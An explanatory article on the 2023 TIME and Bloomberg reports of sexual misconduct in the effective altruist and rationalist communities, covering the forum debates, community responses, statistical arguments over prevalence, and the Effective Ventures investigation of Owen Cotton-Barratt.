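# The TIME and Bloomberg reports of 2023 on sexual misconduct in the effective altruist and rationalist communities

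## The communities and the TIME report of February 2023

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. It took shape around 2010, and its main causes have been global poverty, the treatment of farmed animals and, increasingly, the danger from advanced AI. The rationalist community formed at about the same time on LessWrong, a public discussion site devoted to better reasoning. An outsider's essay, *Effective Altruism* (2020), traces many rationalist habits to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught blogger with a strong interest in AI, whose "Sequences" became the community's founding text.

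In the San Francisco Bay Area, the effective altruist and rationalist communities shared members, parties and work on AI safety, which includes research and policy work to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm, including human extinction. A newcomer might find a grant, a desk and a room in a group house (a shared home whose residents often also work and socialise together) through the same circle of acquaintances. A small number of donors and organisations paid for much of the work, so a dinner companion might also have a say in next year's funding. Most members were men. *Bridging EA's Gender Gap*, by Bakker and Bos, cites a 2020 survey of effective altruists in which 26.9% of respondents identified as female. Some members practised polyamory, which means having several romantic relationships at once with everyone's knowledge. A linked set of such partners is called a "polycule".

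Press interest in the communities rose sharply in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of the largest donors to effective altruism. Vox's *How effective altruism let Sam Bankman-Fried happen* (2022) reported that FTX had once been valued at $32 billion and that at least $1 billion of client money was lost after he moved it to a hedge fund he also owned. Charities that had counted on him lost their funding. After the news site CoinDesk reported that the people running his companies shared a home in the Bahamas and had dated one another, reporters began covering the private lives of effective altruists.

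### What TIME reported

On 3 February 2023 TIME published Charlotte Alter's *Effective Altruism Promises to Do Good Better* (2023). Alter had interviewed more than 30 current and former effective altruists and people who lived among them. Seven women connected to the movement alleged misconduct ranging from harassment and coercion to sexual assault. Many spoke anonymously because a few people and organisations controlled the desirable jobs, and many asked TIME not to name the men. TIME corroborated accounts before printing them, but readers could not check those in which both sides were anonymous.

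The allegations vary considerably. One woman said that a powerful man nearly twice her age had groomed her and had defended sexual relationships between adults and children as natural. Another said that a much older effective altruist had drawn her into his polyamorous relationship while she was in college. A third was an undergraduate when she met a speaker at an EA-affiliated conference who had held significant roles at two EA-aligned organisations. By her account, he asked her age over dinner and soon proposed that she join his polyamorous relationship. Another allegation, which the movement's institutions later investigated, concerned a job interview in Britain. Some of the alleged conduct would be criminal if it happened as described, while some would be legal but is criticised because of differences in age and standing, and because one person needed the other's good opinion.

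The women held the movement itself partly responsible, and Alter grouped their reasons into four categories: the large majority of men, the tangled professional ties, the polyamorous subculture, and the overlap with rationalist groups. The professional ties explain the most. A male majority and open relationships will produce more unwanted propositions, but professional ties mean that refusing one can harm a woman's career. The role of rationalist groups is harder to define. Sonia Joseph, a former effective altruist who spoke under her own name, described a community that thought itself better than others for being more rational, and called the result "misogyny encoded into math". She charged that a taste for argument gives a persistent man a way to keep pressing, and gives bystanders a respectable reason to keep debating when they ought to act.

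### The forum post of November 2022

Keerthana Gopalakrishnan, the woman most closely associated with Alter's account, had already made that charge in public. She said that men at informal EA gatherings had tried three times in one year to talk her into joining a polycule, and that when she declined they shamed her or presented monogamy as the less enlightened choice. In the week FTX fell, she posted *Women and Effective Altruism* (2022) on LessWrong and the EA Forum, the movement's public discussion site. Some of the men who made such advances also controlled funding, she wrote, so women had reason to fear saying no. She asked for a stricter code of conduct and better reporting procedures, and wanted the police, rather than community mediators, to deal with sexual assault.

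TIME quoted the hostile replies to Gopalakrishnan's post. One commenter called it "bigoted" against polyamorous people, and another thought it would "pollute the epistemic environment", meaning make it harder to think clearly about the subject. The quotations are accurate, but the thread was more divided than they suggest. The director of the New York EA group apologised to Gopalakrishnan for what had happened to her and offered help. One commenter had witnessed "some of what has been described in here and worse". Another woman used an alternate account to describe casual misogyny at EA events because she feared that readers would debate her feelings. A female mathematician with several years in EA circles agreed about the blurred boundaries but could not endorse the post, because it made sweeping claims about EA men that did not match her experience. After Gopalakrishnan edited the post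 to make clear that she was describing her own experience, the mathematician wrote that much of her criticism no longer applied.

Other readers objected to an aside about Caroline Ellison, who ran Bankman-Fried's trading firm, because they took it to imply that she owed her position to a relationship with him. On LessWrong, some wanted evidence that EA did worse than comparable communities before they would take the accusation seriously.

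Gopalakrishnan had the post removed within days. In the follow-up thread, *What happened to the Women and Effective Altruism post*, she sorted the replies into those that normalised the problem, those that dismissed it and those that attacked her. Readers there pointed out that the post had a net score of 64 from more than 200 votes, so it had divided the forum. This fairly corrected her description of it as heavily downvoted, but did little to answer her main complaint that commenters had responded to a first-hand report by picking apart its reasoning. She summed up the message of the comments as "Only well articulate, debate sophisticated victims deserve to be heard here". One of the post's most upvoted critics came to a similar view, and regretted that her own objections had earned more votes than the post. Before leaving the thread, Gopalakrishnan mentioned that she and others might talk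 to journalists, and that other women had already left AI safety and EA over the same problems.

### The group house

Alter also reported on a complaint involving a San Francisco group house. Roughly a third of its residents were effective altruists, and it regularly hosted EA events. One woman said she had met the house's male co-leader at an EA conference, and she later dated him. She and a second woman accused him of sexual misconduct, which he denied.

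The other residents opened a shared document to work out what to do. One of them reasoned that if between 1% and 10% of people have committed sexual assault, the chance of living with at least one such person is between 27% and 96%.

The arithmetic is sound. Call the share of offenders in the population *p*. The chance that any one person is not an offender is 1 − *p*, and the chance that none of *n* people is, assuming that they are a random and independent draw, is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of at least one offender is what remains:

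1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

The size of the household, 31 people, is inferred from the published percentages. With *n* = 31, the formula gives 26.8% for *p* = 1% and 96.2% for *p* = 10%. No other whole number fits both rounded figures, since 30 people would give 26% for *p* = 1% and 32 would give 97% for *p* = 10%.

The formula gives a base rate for the household, meaning how likely it is to contain an offender before anyone has been accused. That might be worth knowing in a house where everyone is sure that nobody they live with could do such a thing. But the residents had to judge how likely it was that this man had done what two women said he had done. That depends on the rate for a single person and on how much more often guilty people are accused than innocent people, and *n* does not affect it.

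As an illustration, if 5% of men have committed an assault, and those men are 20 times as likely as other men to be accused, one accusation raises the probability that a man has committed an assault from 5% to about 51%. A second, independent accusation raises it to about 95%. Nobody knows the true ratio, and two accusers who had compared notes would be weaker evidence than two who had not. But any calculation relevant to the case has to include the accusations, and the household formula does not. The resident's upper figure is not reassuring either, because if as many as one person in ten has committed assault, an accusation against a particular person becomes easier to believe.

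One of the accusers later wrote on the EA Forum that five allegations had come from women who did not previously know one another. She said that an effective altruist in the house had calculated the probability that the man had done anything wrong and found it not close enough to certainty to justify serious consequences. Her description does not match the household calculation that TIME printed. The document may have contained a second calculation, or she may have read the first as a judgment of his guilt, which would be understandable in a document about what to do with him.

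A resident who was an effective altruist then suggested a mediator. Gopalakrishnan, who had helped bring the mediator to Alter's attention, wrote on the forum that the mediator had no formal training, interviewed people over Facebook and recommended steps for both accuser and accused. She said people had also told her that the mediator had handled cases for the Center for Applied Rationality, a rationalist training organisation, and that women who discussed a case after a ruling in the man's favour risked losing their place in the community. The accuser thought it unrealistic to expect a fair judgement from anyone with personal or professional ties to one of the parties, and she wanted the movement to hire an outside arbiter. Rochelle Shen, another woman Alter quoted by name, said of how the movement handled allegations, "They want to keep it all in the family."

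### The defence

Julia Wise of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) spoke for the movement in the article. CEA is the charity that runs EA conferences, supports local groups and hosts the EA Forum. Wise belonged to its Community Health team, which receives complaints about people in the community and can bar them from CEA events. She told Alter that she received about 20 complaints a year, that she had no way to compare this figure with wider society, and that her team tried to make consequences proportionate to the conduct. She wondered how anyone could tell a problem with the community from a problem with the Bay Area.

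Her caution about the figure is justified, and it applies whether the figure is read as high or low. Some incidents are never reported, so 20 complaints don't show that misconduct was rare, even though CEA's main conferences drew more than 6,000 attendees in 2022. The following month, people disputed whether abuse was in fact more common in these communities than elsewhere.

Alter also quoted phrases that Wise had published a year earlier, including advice to "give people a second or third chance". They looked damning next to allegations of assault. Wise's husband pointed out on the forum that they came from a table of difficult trade-offs, where the opposite entry warned against turning the community into a place for rehabilitating offenders. Wise explained that she meant people who made inappropriate comments and then received feedback, not people who committed assault, and she added a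 note to the original. One reader accepted this but still thought it strange to offer anyone a third chance.

TIME contrasted the EA cases with #MeToo, the wave of public accusations that from 2017 onwards ended the careers of prominent men in film, media and politics. Those accusations depended on naming the men. In the EA cases, many of the women had asked that the men's names not be published, so press coverage could not hold those men to account where the community's own procedures had not.

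### The first replies on the EA Forum

Wise posted a response on the forum the same day. She wrote that her team had not had a chance to explain what it had already done about the incidents. She said it had acted on some of them years earlier, for instance by banning the accused. In others it had offered help and the woman had not replied. It had never heard of the rest. TIME added a statement from her to the article that day. A colleague of hers then went through the cases one at a time.

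| Account in TIME | What the Community Health team knew | What it had done |
|---|---|---|
| The man who defended relationships between adults and children, and whom a second woman accused of assaulting her in her sleep | It was not certain of his identity, but one account resembled a public accusation against a former rationalist. It knew of the second woman's allegation, and learned of the first only recently | Banned that man from CEA events almost five years earlier |
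| The co-leader of the San Francisco house | It had heard concerns about a year earlier | Decided to admit him to no further CEA events and offered the accuser help |
| Gopalakrishnan's experiences | It had read her post | Wrote to ask whether she wanted to share more |
| The college student and the much older man | Nothing, as far as it could tell | Nothing |
| The undergraduate and the conference speaker | Nothing, as far as it could tell | Nothing |

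The team promised more information later about the job interview. The list is useful evidence because it comes from the body that TIME's sources were criticising. It confirms that women had complained about some of these men well before any reporter called. That does not prove the complaints true, but it makes them hard to dismiss as inventions for the press. The list also supports part of Wise's defence, since it shows that the team had not simply ignored the reports it received. The last two rows show how underreporting appears to the team itself.

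One woman who had spent seven years in a heavily male part of the movement offered reasons why women had not come forward. As a teenager she had received inappropriate comments from senior researchers and assumed she was misreading them. Later approaches were deniable, since an invitation to a bar might have been about research. Most of the men were respectful, but for a time it seemed to her that every senior researcher she asked for mentorship tried to date her instead and avoided her once she declined, and her career suffered. When she moved to the Bay Area for a doctorate, a couple of people, all men as far as she knew, controlled access to the shared workspace, networking events and extra funding she needed. One or more of them had shown romantic interest in her. There were so few women in her field that an anonymous complaint would have identified her.

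She did not blame the Community Health team and could not think of anything it might have done. A ban has to target someone who did something wrong, and the harm here came from a series of men, none of whom had individually done anything a code of conduct would forbid. Other commenters gave simpler reasons why people might not report to the team. Some had not known that it investigated complaints, and one noticed that none of the movement's introductory material seemed to mention it. Another said that people often have complicated feelings about reporting a friend or a partner.

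Polyamory divided the forum, as it had in November. Its defenders argued that pressing someone who has said no is just as wrong when a monogamous man does it, and that TIME and Gopalakrishnan were feeding a prejudice against a minority. One reader replied that there will be more propositions where people in committed relationships are free to make them. The two sides were closer than the tone of the thread suggests. One commenter who had denied that polyamory was a risk factor conceded that being open to new partners was one, whatever the relationship was called, and said that a closed polyamorous group posed no more risk than a marriage. The accuser from the group house thought it was bad faith to equate polyamory with predation, but added that predators very often used it to pressure women, telling those who refused that they were closed-minded.

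### Who can police a movement without members

Later that month, Vox's Future Perfect section published *Why effective altruism struggles on sexual misconduct* (2023), which examined the question of enforcement. Bankman-Fried's foundation had awarded the section a $200,000 grant before FTX fell. The article's writer belonged to the community and had taken part in informal misconduct inquiries in other subcultures. An employee can complain to a personnel department and then hire a lawyer, and a conference guest can go to the organisers, but much of EA life happens outside both settings. One of the women in TIME described harassment over a dinner in New York, where no organisation had authority. EA has no membership to grant or revoke, so anyone can call a party or a house "EA", and the label can lead guests to expect the protections of a professional body.

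Future Perfect distinguished two difficulties. The first is finding out what happened. The writer had concluded from experience that most people, working unpaid in their spare time, lack the skill to support victims, protect others and establish the truth. The San Francisco house is a fair example. The second is that even when the truth can be found, it is often nobody's job to look for it or act on it. Wise told Future Perfect that her team would advise local organisers who asked, but "ultimately we don't control community members' decisions", especially in informal settings.

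The writer doubted that CEA had the resources to identify dangerous people across the whole community and not only at its own events, though this would be the obvious remedy. The writer also saw a risk in trying, because if CEA failed, people would believe that someone was policing their surroundings when nobody was.

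## The Bloomberg feature of March 2023 and the dispute over how common abuse was

On 7 March 2023, a month after TIME's report, Bloomberg Businessweek published a feature by Ellen Huet on the Bay Area circles most worried about AI. Alter had written mainly about effective altruists, while Huet gave more room to rationalists and AI safety researchers. She interviewed eight women about harassment and abuse in these circles. Five said men in the community had committed sexual assault or other sexual misconduct against them, and some of the five asked her not to name them. Sonia Joseph and Rochelle Shen had spoken to both reporters, so adding the two articles' totals would count some people twice.

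Much of the feature is about how worry over AI became a well-funded career. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published a blog post explaining his new zeal to prevent an AI catastrophe. Open Philanthropy's grants to longtermist causes, which aim to protect the far future, rose from $2 million in 2015 to more than $100 million in 2021. In 2019 it gave $7.7 million to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky's research organisation. Larissa Hesketh-Rowe, a former chief executive of CEA, told Huet that she had never been clear how anyone could tell whether their work was making AI safer, and that people deferred to high-status members on this question. If results are hard to measure, people have to judge researchers largely by reputation, and an accusation of sexual misconduct then threatens the main evidence that a man's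 work is valuable.

Huet also reported psychotic episodes among people connected to MIRI. Jessica Taylor, who worked there, spent three weeks in hospital in 2017 with delusions that she was "intrinsically evil" and had destroyed much of the world. On LessWrong, she described a job that sometimes involved imagining the worst suffering an AI might inflict, among colleagues who believed they might "make God" or destroy everything. She had taken psychedelics, she said for therapeutic reasons, but she also blamed a workplace where it was hard to separate nightmare scenarios from daily life. Huet wrote that several people in Taylor's circle had similar episodes, and that one died by suicide in 2018 and another in 2021.

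A critic on the EA Forum objected that no MIRI researcher had suffered a psychotic break in about a decade. Another reader cited the date of Taylor's breakdown and her December 2021 statement that at least two other former employees had experienced psychosis in the past few years. Nobody in the exchange had a rate of psychosis to compare with other workplaces, and Taylor's drug use complicates the case readers know most about. The episodes are weak evidence that fear of AI makes people ill, but they show how completely some people had absorbed that fear.

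### How high stakes can excuse misconduct

Huet's central claim is that this fear affected how women were treated. She found people in the community reasoning that advanced AI may kill everyone, that a small number of researchers may be able to prevent it, and that even a slight improvement in their chances therefore outweighs almost any harm to one person. By this reasoning, when one of these researchers mistreats a woman, the harm seems minor compared with the good he may do. A complaint that removes him from his position or damages the field's reputation seems to endanger everyone, so the woman who makes it is seen as the problem.

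Qiaochu Yuan, a former rationalist, left a mathematics doctorate at Berkeley once he took seriously the idea that AI could wipe out humanity within 20 years. He told Huet that this belief can easily be used to manipulate people, who will do "all sorts of crazy stuff" if they think it helps prevent the end of the world. Huet compared the community to the paper clip maximiser, an imaginary AI from a thought experiment, which pursues one goal so single-mindedly that it destroys everything else.

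Some of the incidents fit her claim closely. One woman said that a prominent AI researcher had sexually abused her. After she confronted him, she lost job offers, speaking engagements and invitations to AI events. People told her that allegations of misconduct harmed the advancement of AI safety, and one suggested that killing herself would be an "agentic" option, a term rationalists use to praise bold initiative. Joseph said that when she asked about stories of misconduct by male leaders, her peers dismissed them as minor character flaws compared with the threat of an AI apocalypse. In both accounts, someone makes the argument explicitly. However, readers have only the women's word for these conversations, and in the first case they don't know who the woman or the man is.

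Other incidents can be explained without beliefs about extinction. A writer on the edge of the community said that a prominent rationalist had called her a "5-year-old in a hot 20-year-old's body". Angela Pang said that a man in the community assaulted her, first admitted wrongdoing and later denied it. She told Huet that people believed her but did not care enough to act. On the EA Forum she added that Julia Wise had treated her respectfully and had wanted to ban the man, while Pang had hoped for more options. She also said that she blamed parts of the rationalist community much more than CEA. Shen recalled a mediator telling her, "You don't want to ruin his career", and many institutions that have no aim of saving the world protect men in the same way.

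Joseph also described a dinner when she was 22 at which a startup founder of about 40 argued that sexual relationships between 12-year-old girls and adult men were normal and a noble way to pass on knowledge. She said he then followed her home, insisted on staying and slept on her living-room floor, and that she felt unsafe until he left. TIME had reported the conversation, which Joseph's roommate confirmed hearing about from her, but not what happened afterwards. According to Huet, many in the community thought their rationality had made obsolete the moral codes of "NPCs", a video-game term for background characters that rationalists used for outsiders. That belief could excuse harm even in a group that did not care about AI.

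Several effective altruists attacked the high-stakes argument on its own terms. One wrote that letting misconduct damage a career deters others, and that callous, predatory people are bad for a research community however clever they seem. The argument also leaves out the accuser's future work while counting the accused man's. Joseph, for example, was also an AI researcher, and she left the Bay Area for Canada.

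### The Dill case

The best-documented case in the feature is Brent Dill, a rationalist who volunteered and worked for the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR). In 2018 two people accused him of abusing them during their relationships with him. Both were 19 at the time, and he was about twice their age. They said he had used drugs and emotional manipulation to pressure them into sexual situations far beyond what they were comfortable with. Three posts on Medium made allegations against him public.

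CFAR already had a body for such complaints, the Alumni Community Disputes Council, which it had appointed in 2017. The council consisted of three unpaid volunteers, one of them on CFAR's staff. Earlier in 2018 it had investigated Dill and advised that a ban was unnecessary. When the Medium posts appeared, the council emailed details of that investigation to a number of people in the community. Huet quoted the council's summary, which called Dill "aligned with CFAR's goals and strategy" and credited him with "a sense of heroic responsibility". The summary is the strongest support for her argument because it shows in writing that the people judging a complaint weighed the accused man's usefulness to the mission.

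Two days after the email, following an outcry, CFAR barred Dill from its activities, disbanded the council and apologised. It said the email had named an accuser who had trusted the council to be discreet, and had wrongly claimed that the Medium posts contained nothing new. CFAR also said it had asked the council only whether to bar Dill from its spaces on the evidence then available, but the council had presented its answer as something closer to a verdict on him and on all the accusations. CFAR called the ban a provisional precaution and "not a statement of judgment". Dill did not respond to Huet's requests for comment.

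CFAR published a fuller account in 2019. It wrote that most of its staff had not known of the abuse allegations before they became public, but that it had long had enough evidence to notice that Dill might be harmful and had failed to look into it. It suspected that it had given him social legitimacy by letting him attend and assist at events. One effective altruist who had pressed CFAR's leaders to be this open thought the first statements had made its mistakes look much milder than they were.

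In 2023 both sides cited the Dill case in support of their views. Critics said that CFAR had stood by Dill until public pressure forced it to act, and that people with bad judgement had kept their positions. Defenders replied that the pressure had come from the community itself, since almost everyone outside CFAR had wanted him gone. LessWrong had also banned him, although the moderator responsible cited related patterns of argument and misbehaviour, not the allegations themselves. Both accounts are accurate. Public pressure succeeded after the formal procedure failed, but it came only once painful private details had appeared publicly online.

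A commenter on the EA Forum warned against generalising from Dill's ban. The commenter argued that women who let a reporter print identifying details tend to be those whose community supported them, while women who faced retaliation stay anonymous, so the named cases will look better handled than the rest. Another reader replied that women also stay anonymous for other reasons, and that some may never have reported anything to the community. On either view, Dill's ban is a poor guide to what happened in the anonymous cases.

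### What the article left out

The most common complaint in the two threads was that Huet had omitted dates and not mentioned that communities had barred some of the accused. This is partly fair. She dated both the Dill case and Taylor's breakdown, and she reported CFAR's ban. But she did not mention that the man at Joseph's dinner, whom several readers thought they recognised, was no longer welcome in several rationalist settings, so a reader could easily conclude that nobody had acted. A month before the feature, CEA had told the forum that it had barred the man it suspected, and that the ban was almost five years old.

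Others answered that the exclusion was incomplete. In 2020 the man whom readers had in mind was invited to speak at an unofficial online meetup for readers of Slate Star Codex, a blog popular with rationalists. The blog's author barred the man from his own events but had no part in this one. No one objected to the announcement on LessWrong, and the talk went ahead. The organiser, who lived in Israel and was out of touch with Bay Area disputes, later apologised. A co-founder of CFAR had meanwhile apologised publicly for her part in the man's ostracism, which she called unjust, and written that the community should include him.

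A commenter also found his name on an archived list, from February 2022, of people who could award small grants for a grant fund. Someone who worked closely with the fund first denied that the man had any role there, then conceded that he had one, put his initial budget at $200,000 and said he was no longer on the list. The same person found the man manipulative and did not want him in the community, but knew of no allegation of sexual abuse that seemed credible.

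The episode illustrates the enforcement problem that Future Perfect had described in February. Each host could exclude the man, but nobody was responsible for establishing what he had done or warning the next host. One LessWrong commenter thought the accusations were credible enough to investigate if the man posed a risk to more people. The commenter had not investigated them and felt that the community's current distance from him was about right.

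Women in the threads disagreed. An alignment researcher said she had never experienced anything close to sexual misconduct in the community and thought the article was extremely biased. Somebody replied that abusers pick out vulnerable and isolated people and can seem charming to everyone else. Another woman who researched AI said she had experienced abuse in these communities, found the minimising in the comments horrifying and no longer wanted to visit the site. "This is how women get driven out of AI," she wrote. A third thought it was bad there "as it is everywhere to some degree". All three may have described their own experience accurately, since a few offenders can do a lot of harm in a community where most women never meet them.

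Some of the comments were curt because long-standing users were tired of the subject. They had argued over these cases years before and did not see why a hostile article should make them start again. One considered writing a full history of abuse in the community, and said people had held back from doing so for fear that journalists would quote them out of context. Newcomers therefore had little to go on except the article and dismissive comments, which, as one reader pointed out, was likely to put off women in particular.

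### What the sex ratio implies

Neither reporter could show whether abuse was more common in these communities than elsewhere. A commenter who posted in both threads argued that women in them might face more harassment even if the men were no worse than other men. Suppose that 1% of men harass women. A group of 1,000 people that is 10% women contains 900 men, and so 9 harassers to 100 women. A group of 1,000 with equal numbers contains 500 men, and so 5 harassers to 500 women. That is 0.09 harassers per woman in the first group and 0.01 in the second, a ninefold difference. If *h* is the share of men who harass and *w* is the share of women in the group, the number of harassers per woman is

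*h* × (1 − *w*) / *w*

The example assumes that only men harass and only women are targets, that the same share of men harass in both groups, and that a harasser pursues just as many women where there are few of them as where there are many. The result depends heavily on the last assumption. If instead everyone met the same number of people at random, and a harasser bothered every woman he met, he would bother fewer women in the mostly male group. A woman's exposure would then depend only on the share of men among the people she met, which is 90% in one group and 50% in the other, and the difference would fall from ninefold to 1.8-fold. The true difference is probably between these two figures, since a man who meets few women may approach the same ones repeatedly.

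The figure of 10% fits the rationalists better than the effective altruists. One commenter put the ratio of women to men at 1 to 9 among rationalists and 1 to 2 in EA. In the 2020 survey of effective altruists, 26.9% were women. At that share, women would face about 2.7 times the exposure of women in an evenly split group on the first assumption, and about 1.5 times on the second. Under either assumption, showing that the men offend at an average rate would not show that the women are as safe as they would be elsewhere.

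### Base rates and missing reports

Defenders on LessWrong cited a 2015 Slate Star Codex essay on how easily a writer can find many examples of bad behaviour in any large group, even when the behaviour is rare. If Huet could have found eight such women just as easily in an ordinary community, finding them is no evidence that this one is worse. One defender thought journalists would have written the same article whether abuse was half as common or twice as common.

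That is a good argument about frequency, but it gives no reason to think the community is better than average either, and it doesn't address how people treated the women who complained. Another commenter pointed out that the staff of an EA organisation don't need a comparison with other communities, because they should reduce misconduct as far as they can whatever happens elsewhere. A woman deciding whether to join does need it, because she could join another community instead. Anyone who blames the misconduct on tunnel vision about AI, as Huet did, needs it too, since an ordinary amount of abuse requires no special cause. Huet's evidence therefore better supports the narrower claim that some people used fear of extinction as an excuse.

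Critics replied that victims report only a small part of all sexual assault, so there were many more cases than the known ones. They added that harassed women had left the movement and that warnings kept others from joining. A defender answered that every community has unreported cases, so they don't affect the comparison. That is true only if victims in both communities report equally often. If one community has twice as much abuse and its victims report half as often, the two will show the same number of reports. The defender suggested that rationalist norms of plain speaking might even raise reporting, but the women in TIME feared the few people who controlled jobs in their field, which suggests the opposite.

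The defender rightly noted that women who never joined cannot change the rate among those who did. Women who left are harder to dismiss, and the defender conceded that their departures might distort the figures. The defender also suggested that women might put up with more bad behaviour in these communities than in a games club because they think work on AI alignment is important. That may well be true, but by suggesting it the defender conceded part of Huet's case.

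Young (2026), in *EA sexual harassment*, estimated the rate of sexual misconduct in EA from the 19 or so cases of interpersonal harm that CEA's Community Health team handled in 2021. He judged that 3 to 6 of them clearly involved sexual misconduct, which is a yearly rate of 0.03% to 0.13% in a community of 4,700 to 10,000 people. Harvard, Stanford and MIT publish counts under Title IX, the American law against sex discrimination in education. Their yearly rates are 0.6% to 2% for disclosures and 0.09% to 0.17% for formal investigations. Young concluded that the evidence did not show EA to be unusually bad.

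His readers objected that the two kinds of count are not comparable. Many university employees must report misconduct they hear about, while an employee of an EA organisation would probably complain to a manager and never contact CEA. Many people who count as effective altruists take part only online, which makes the community look larger than the group at risk. One critic first suggested that the EA figure might be several hundred times too low, then backed down, and Young took the revised estimate to be a factor of between 2 and 20. A twentyfold correction would give 0.6% to 2.6%, about the same as the universities' disclosure rate, so the comparison is inconclusive.

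Complaints can leave out much of what people experience. One woman who replied to *EA sexual harassment* said men had made advances to her at more than half of the ten or so EA conferences she had attended, but, as far as she could recall, at none of about 20 other professional conferences. She had not reported any of the advances, partly because the mix of social and professional life left her unsure what the rules were. She thought things had improved in recent years. Another woman, who worked in Washington, had found EA organisers far more helpful over an incident than she would have expected in her industry.

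Young also quoted figures from a survey of Slate Star Codex readers. Among the women, 18% of effective altruists and 20% of the others reported sexual harassment at work at some point in their lives. For harassment outside work, the figures were 57% and 61%, respectively. The questions covered harassment anywhere, by anyone, so the answers are weak evidence about EA itself.

### Attempts to measure

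A better survey would ask about harassment within the community and include people who had never complained. CEA had begun working toward this before either article appeared. Catherine's *Plans for investigating and improving the experience of women* (2023) says that she and a colleague on the Community Health team started the project at the end of 2022 because of distressing accounts that women had posted on the forum. Her plan, published in February, was to begin with existing material such as the regular EA Survey, conference feedback forms and reports to her own team. She was open to finding that things were really bad or that they were not.

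In the Bloomberg thread, two commenters disagreed about who should measure how common abuse was. One wanted an outside firm, like those agencies had hired when allegations arose among researchers in Antarctica, because the public would discount a reassuring report from people with a stake in EA's reputation. This commenter also argued that women who had left might speak more freely to outsiders, and that the firm could ask in confidence for offenders' names to find out whether a few men were responsible for many of the incidents. The other commenter feared that outsiders would not understand a community spread across offices, conferences, courses and parties, and preferred Rethink Priorities, a research organisation within the movement but separate from CEA.

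On 15 December 2023, Rethink Priorities invited effective altruists to take a general survey and then, if they wished, an EA Climate and Harassment Survey, which the Community Health team had requested (Moss 2023, *Announcing Surveys on Community Health, Causes, and Harassment*). The second survey dealt mainly with sexual harassment and experiences related to gender. It was expected to take between 5 and 30 minutes and was due to close on 1 January 2024, which gave respondents just over two weeks, across the Christmas holidays. Rethink Priorities posted the invitation on the forum and emailed it to people who had agreed to further contact in the previous EA Survey, so it was least likely to reach women who had already left the community.

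*Updates on Community Health Survey Results*, by Moss, Jamie E and Sleegers, later reported on the general survey. Neither Rethink Priorities nor CEA appears to have published results from the harassment survey, so its sample, response rate and findings are unknown. CEA's own project later included about 40 interviews. Young looked for its conclusions in May 2026 and found none published.

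## The Effective Ventures investigation and the reforms, 2023 to 2026

Nobody managed to measure how common misconduct was, but one allegation in TIME led to a formal inquiry. A woman told Alter that an influential effective altruist had arranged for her to fly to Britain for a job interview. She said she was surprised to learn she would be staying in his home, and that when she arrived he told her he had needed to masturbate before seeing her.

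The man was Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher, and the incident took place before February 2018. In 2020 he became a trustee of the British arm of Effective Ventures (EV), a pair of charities, one British and one American, that was then CEA's legal parent. So when the woman complained to Julia Wise of the Community Health team in 2021, he sat on a board that had authority, at least formally, over the team handling her complaint.

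### What Wise did with the complaint

Zabel, Beckstead and colleagues named Owen Cotton-Barratt in February 2023 in *EV UK board statement on Owen's resignation*, written on behalf of the remaining trustees. Wise gave her own account in the replies. She had told the woman about her own friendship with Cotton-Barratt. They went ahead because neither could think of a better option, though the woman thought it unhealthy that people with power in EA were so closely tied to one another. Wise spoke to Cotton-Barratt and some of his colleagues, and he apologised. The woman wrote to Wise that she felt relieved and appreciated the help.

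The complaint therefore looked settled, but Wise had done little about the risk to other women. She learned, in some cases from Cotton-Barratt himself, of a couple of other questionable interactions, none of which seemed as serious on its own as the complaint. A few months before the TIME article, he told her that he had made another woman uncomfortable, and Wise did not contact that woman. She later wrote that she should have taken the pattern more seriously.

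Two people who sat on EV boards heard part of the story in other roles, Toby Ord as Cotton-Barratt's colleague at an Oxford research institute and Nicole Ross as Wise's colleague and later her manager. Wise told the full boards only on 3 February 2023, the day TIME published. When a reader asked whether Cotton-Barratt would ever have been investigated without the article, Wise said she hoped she would eventually have gone to the board, but admitted that she might not have.

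### Cotton-Barratt's account

Cotton-Barratt resigned on 11 February. Nine days later, in *A statement and an apology*, Cotton-Barratt (2023) wrote that he had made significant mistakes and that he was not accusing the woman of telling the reporter anything inaccurate. He said that they had been friends experimenting with unusual frankness, including about sex, and that both had overshared. He said that he had suggested her for the job but did not belong to the organisation and had no part in its decision. His work connecting people with jobs came later, he added, although he could see why she had thought of him in that role.

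His draft had mentioned "feelings of mutual attraction", but when he checked it with her, she said that this had not been her experience. He kept the episode in the published version to illustrate what had gone wrong: he was older and better connected, so she felt pressure to match his manner, and he mistook this for enthusiasm. Her correction also weakens the main context he offered, since frankness between friends is less of an excuse if one of them did not feel free to object.

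He disclosed four other occasions on which he had expressed attraction in ways he now regretted. He stopped recommending grants, organising events and taking on new people to mentor, and said he would decide with his therapist when to resume. Hattie Caroll, a forum commenter, pointed out that he had spent years advising funders, hiring junior researchers and hosting residential workshops, all roles in which such mistakes are more likely. She also feared that the warm reception of his apology would discourage other women from reporting. Another commenter objected that the decision to resume should not depend on his judgement, because that judgement had failed.

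The woman had deliberately not named him. She told him in an email that she wanted to draw attention to systemic problems, and that individuals could be expected to misjudge things sometimes.

### The law firm's inquiry

The EV boards commissioned the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills to lead an inquiry into Cotton-Barratt's conduct and the Community Health team's response. The boards published their conclusions in January 2024 in *EV investigation into Owen and Community Health*. The investigators interviewed Cotton-Barratt, Wise, Ross, Ord and several women who, as far as Wise knew, had relevant dealings with Cotton-Barratt. They also read messages from the time. Ross took no part in the boards' deliberations.

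Only the boards and their lawyers saw the full report, and the people interviewed had no chance to respond to it. This protected the women's anonymity, but it left the public with the boards' conclusions and little of the evidence. The inquiry also relied on Wise's knowledge to find the women, although it was also investigating what she knew and did. It could easily have missed anyone she had never heard about.

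The boards agreed unanimously that Cotton-Barratt had repeatedly expressed sexual or romantic interest in women who were younger and less influential than he was. The frequency and content of his advances had upset several of them, and some could not easily avoid him, for instance while staying at his house. He had not consistently acknowledged conflicts of interest. Some incidents came after Wise had told him such behaviour was inappropriate. The boards called his conduct sexual misconduct and said it had caused substantial harm, which he should at least partly have foreseen.

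He accepted that the findings gave a broadly accurate impression but disputed one, which outsiders have no way to verify. The boards had found that in at least one case he kept making unwanted attempts at contact after being asked to stop. He said that he had understood the answer as a settled "no" and had not realised that some of what he said afterwards would come across as continued interest. A defender wrote that he held written evidence against the finding. He replied that he didn't completely agree with the defender's description, and that he could not show the boards his evidence without endangering the anonymity of the woman involved.

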